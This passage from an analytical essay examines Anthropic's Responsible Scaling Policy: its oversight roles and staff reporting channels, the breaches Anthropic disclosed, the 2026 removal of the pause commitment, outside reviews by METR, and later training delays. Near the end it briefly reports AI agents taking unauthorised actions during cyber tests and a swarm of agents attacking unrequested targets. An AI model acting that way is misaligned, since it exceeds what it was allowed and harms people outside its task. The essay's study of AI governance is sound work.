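Co-founder Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Kaplan took over in October 2024. Version 3.4 does not name the holder, so it leaves open whether Kaplan still has the job.

The obvious objection is that the officer is a founder and senior executive checking a company he helps to run. His duties make this conflict of interest worse, because he also approves models, interprets ambiguous rules, hears complaints that someone has broken them, and joins the chief executive in proposing amendments. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post who cited an Anthropic employee. That reduces their personal gain from a release, but a founder who believes the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier also has non-financial reasons to approve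 one.

Giving the job to a senior officer helps make teams follow the policy. A compliance manager several levels down could object to a training run but would struggle to stop it, and Anthropic described strong executive backing as essential to getting the work done. But a senior officer is a poor check on the leadership, so that check has to come from the other people who can see what the officer decides.

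### Staff, board and outside reviewers

Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously. Amodei had promised a whistleblower policy before ASL-3, and Anthropic had one by May 2024, although reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 2.2 promised protection from retaliation and a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. Under version 3.4, staff can also report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and the board receives quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. Anthropic also introduced a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Its agreements with employees must not stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

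These channels are useful only if staff know enough to complain. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted ones with everyone who has regular clearance.

The Alignment Stress Testing team, which Hubinger led, was meant to be a "second line of defense" that looked for faults in Anthropic's tests and in how it carried out the policy. The team questioned whether the tests of Claude 3 Opus had drawn out the model's full abilities. Anthropic passed these comments to the board and summarised them in a report to the US Department of Commerce. This is good evidence that internal criticism reached the directors, but it doesn't show that the criticism changed any decision.

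Others mostly make the decisions and then inform the board and the Trust. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer decided whether a model could go ahead and shared the decision with both bodies before acting. Version 3.4 gives the two bodies a veto in one case. Both must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's argument for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk from other developers. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewer. The Trust has more power than it had under the old policy, but the new policy does not specify who decides whether an argument relies heavily enough on the claim about other developers to trigger the veto.

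About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Joseph had told 80,000 Hours that he would feel more comfortable with external auditors, but that there were not yet any whom everyone trusted to certify a model. The yearly review is narrower than such a certification. It covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so reviewers could find that a report was missing but not that a report reached the wrong conclusion. Neither version of the policy commits Anthropic to publishing the findings.

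### The breaches that Anthropic disclosed

The clearest record of non-compliance comes from Anthropic's own review of its first year under the RSP, published in October 2024. Besides the round of tests that finished three days late, Anthropic reported three lapses:

- It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring.
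- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that version 1.0 called for.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The company deserves some credit for publishing faults that outsiders would probably not have found. The missing techniques were the most serious fault, since a test that fails to draw out a dangerous ability can leave a model under the wrong safeguards. Five months earlier, Joseph had named this as his main worry about the policy.

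Anthropic dealt with that lapse by tracking such gaps systematically. It dealt with the other three at least partly by changing the policy to lengthen the interval between tests, clarify the wording on the autonomy tasks and remove the fixed buffer. The two lessons it drew were that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track compliance better.

Later versions also changed what Anthropic commits to disclose about non-compliance. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would periodically release information on internal reports of possible non-compliance. Version 3.4 requires its Risk Reports to describe noteworthy departures from its stated safeguards. But when an employee's report of a breach proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic says only that it "may provide public notice".

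## How defenders argue since the pause commitment was removed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pause commitment, which Amodei, Kaplan and Hubinger had all cited. Since then, defenders have had to explain why Anthropic was right to drop it and what constrains the company without it.

### What changed in February 2026

The new text separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every leading developer should do. GovAI compared the old and new policies and found these main differences:

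| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop development or deployment if the required safeguards are not ready | No commitment |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | At least ASL-3 protections, whatever competitors do |
| Theft of model weights by states | Stronger security required at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
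| Models that automate AI research | An "affirmative case" that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | A recommendation that developers give a "strong argument"; Anthropic commits to pursue its own Roadmap goals |
| Competitors with better safeguards | No commitment | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |
| Publication | Reports on particular models and safeguards | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

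Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, but it gave up promises about future models. For those models, the old policy started with strict requirements that the company could relax if rivals did not have similar ones. The new policy starts with weaker requirements, and the company adopts stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. People at Anthropic now have to argue for the stricter safeguard rather than for an exception to it.

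### The escape clause

Defenders correctly point out that the old promise always had an exception, but that exception grew. GovAI traces it to version 1.0, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. A footnote in version 2.0 let Anthropic loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for US government action.

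In early 2024, version 1.0 of the policy would have let Anthropic match a competitor that trained a dangerous model with weak safeguards only if that competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. A year later, the policy could have let Anthropic do so even without that imminent threat. So when Amodei, Kaplan and Hubinger described the policy in 2023, they were describing something close to an unconditional promise. Even in May 2025, Anthropic opened the policy by calling it "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and put the exception in a footnote.

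METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommended a broad escape clause in 2023, when it developed the idea of RSPs with Karnofsky. But a company could use METR's clause only after exhausting other ways of preventing the danger. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed to invoke the clause, but decided against it. He expected that invoking it would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient. He may be right about the public reaction, but rewriting the policy early also spared Anthropic the admission that invoking the clause required. The new policy keeps part of that admission. If Anthropic proceeds with high-risk models, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with those of competitors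 and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

### The arguments for the change

Kaplan defended the change in an interview with *TIME*, summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. He said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the change was a U-turn. Amodei and the board had approved it unanimously.

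As GovAI reports it, the full argument starts from the premise that the risk of catastrophe depends on all the leading developers. If Anthropic stops to finish its safeguards while the others carry on, less responsible companies take the lead and Anthropic loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier, so its pause makes the world less safe. That last step is the hardest for outsiders to check, because a company that only wanted to keep selling its best models would say the same thing. One of Karnofsky's readers raised the related problem that companies are cautious or reckless because of what they do, so a cautious company that speeds up to match a reckless one is no longer cautious.

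Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, relies less on arguments about competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the change was mainly about fixing design flaws. He had wanted RSPs to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to one.

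Readers compared this with Karnofsky's earlier work, and one pointed to his report on if-then commitments. He replied that he had always expected such commitments to work through government policy, and that he had generally discussed escape clauses too. The report does discuss them, so his position looks fairly consistent. But his reply does not account for what others at Anthropic had said. Hubinger had thought there was a reasonable chance that the company would pause, and Joseph had said that it should if it could not meet its security requirements.

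Karnofsky also disagrees with part of the official argument. GovAI describes Anthropic's reasoning as a collective action problem, in which companies would be safer if they all slowed down but each would lose by going first. Karnofsky doubts that this fits the current race, because he thinks some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a policy of adopting stricter safeguards when others do will rarely lead Anthropic to adopt them.

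#### Pressure on risk assessments

Karnofsky argues that the pause commitment made it harder to assess risk honestly. The next thresholds seemed to require security against state-backed thieves. He saw no way to achieve that in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect was similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance models would cross those thresholds within two years. Staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could be extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

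This is a believable account from someone who worked on the policy full-time, and it is not flattering to Anthropic. It suggests that the old commitment had some force, since nobody would feel pressure to avoid a threshold if crossing it had no consequences. Unfortunately, some of that pressure fell on the people judging the models.

Anthropic could relieve the pressure by removing the pause commitment, or by keeping it and having outsiders make the judgement. Karnofsky favours outside review but describes it as experimental. Suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the work. That is a good reason to introduce outside review gradually, but it does not show that Anthropic had to drop the pause first.

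Karnofsky also worries about a long "grey zone" in which a company can prove neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. Anthropic ran a well-resourced randomised trial, but more than nine months after activating ASL-3 it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused alone on such evidence would look deluded and encourage its rivals. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but does not trust himself to specify them in advance.

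This is a serious objection to fixed thresholds. It also applies to the central idea of the 2023 policy, that a company should decide beforehand what it would do.

#### Achievable goals and the cost of revision

Karnofsky argues that the best goals are ambitious but achievable, and that the ASL-4 requirements were so daunting that staff could either attempt long shots or improve security bit by bit and hope to have enough time. He compares setting goals to running five kilometres, where trying to beat a personal record produces a faster time than trying to beat the world record. He thinks the old policy worked mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew that the company's leaders had publicly backed a goal. Staff who miss such a goal can still face embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews.

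The jailbreak-finding goal that Anthropic met in October fits this theory, but it is only one goal. Karnofsky himself calls it an open question whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments. Anthropic promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it, but it can still lower a goal for other reasons. An achievable goal may also fall well short of what would make a model safe.

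Karnofsky answers the charge that a company can revise its commitments whenever it likes by saying that he began pushing for this change in February 2025 and that it took "a very long and effortful process". That year of internal work counts against the claim that Anthropic can abandon any promise overnight, but the change still came before the stricter safeguards were due. Karnofsky would like future revisions to meet somewhat less resistance than this one did.

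### The charge of a broken promise

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Habryka complains that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses before the Sirens. When he asked whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, employees replied that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. At most, they warned him that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more, not that the policy depended on other companies adopting similar ones. Habryka exempts Karnofsky, who he says was clear with him.

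Another reader said people had relied on the promise and even made career decisions because of it. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, but not to remove the if-then rule. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what. Habryka's account of private conversations supplies some of that detail, although outsiders cannot check it. Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, concedes that staff made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and Tom Brown's phrase "holy document" is a public example.

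GovAI reacted badly to the change at first and became more positive after studying it. Its analysts thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise to pause and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third because it was the most honest about what the company would really do. They were also less troubled than other critics because they had never thought a pause was likely.

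GovAI still believes the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old commitment would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. A Risk Report that finds the risk too high but defends deployment will not provoke the same reaction. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and GovAI worries that some will copy the looser commitments without the added transparency.

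GovAI's point about honesty is a good reason to prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, but it does not address the objections of people who trusted the old policy. Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic for breaking its promises. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits the company with taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifice, but still finds its safety culture inadequate.

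### What constrains Anthropic now

The revisions since February have changed the position only a little. Version 3.1 permits Anthropic to pause but does not require it to. GovAI had noticed that version 3.0 left unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unilateral commitments. The Trust's new power to demand outside reviews is more useful, because version 3.0 required a review only if a model was extremely capable and Anthropic had heavily redacted the report. The later changes to capability thresholds matter less, because crossing a threshold now has fewer automatic consequences.

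California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to have a safety framework and follow it. But Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, as GovAI notes, so a promise in the RSP seems to become enforceable only if Anthropic repeats it there or the law already requires it. The Risk Reports have the most legal support, since their contents broadly match what SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already require. Neither state law appears to restore the pause commitment, because a requirement that a company follow its own framework covers only what the company put in it.

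Outside reviewers have had more effect, at least on what the public knows. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" to confidently rule out misalignment. Unpublished examples also led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

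A qualified outsider saw private evidence and publicly disagreed with the company's reasoning, which is what defenders hoped transparency would achieve. METR's reassurance depends on the limits of current models, though, so it may not hold as models become more capable.

In the next review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. But METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones relied on redacted evidence.

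According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI itself explained much of the increase. Version 3.0 of the policy had set its research threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The two measures use different baselines, and Anthropic has since reworded the threshold twice, but the question of what happens when a model crosses it is no longer remote.

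### Slowing down without the commitment

Anthropic has slowed down several times since it removed its commitment to pause. Stan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* that the company withheld its strongest model in the first half of 2026 before releasing it. In June the company also raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

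In July, Anthropic disclosed that its AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended riskier kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks. The company did pause, but it did so after incidents, whereas the 2023 policy was supposed to make it stop before anything went wrong.

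In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He also made a new unilateral commitment that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Seven months earlier, Kaplan had argued that unilateral commitments did not make sense, but giving evaluators access sets Anthropic back in the race much less than a pause would.

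Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. That is a fair point, and it means withholding a release deals with only part of the danger.

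Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and weight security. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. He also promised an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

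The delay followed the logic of the old rule, since the company waited because its safeguards were not good enough. But Anthropic's leaders set the standard themselves, and nobody outside could have predicted when they would apply it. This supports Habryka's view that a pause depends on whether the leadership wants one. The delay also weakens the argument that a company in a race would lose too much by slowing down alone. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

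Critics questioned how much the delay would achieve. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of initial training and would now spend its computing power on later stages. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues during it. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait looked more valuable because it might postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress.

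Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not specify what evidence would change his mind. He also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law would resemble the rule in version 1.0 but apply to every company. The proposal fits the argument that Anthropic cannot pause alone, and it partly answers GovAI's complaint that the company should push harder for regulation.

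Anthropic and OpenAI are also discussing limits that companies could adopt without waiting for a law. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In December, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it does not capture what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. Pachocki's proposal has the same if-then form as the 2023 policy, and if competitors also accepted it, Kaplan's objection to unilateral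 commitments would no longer apply.
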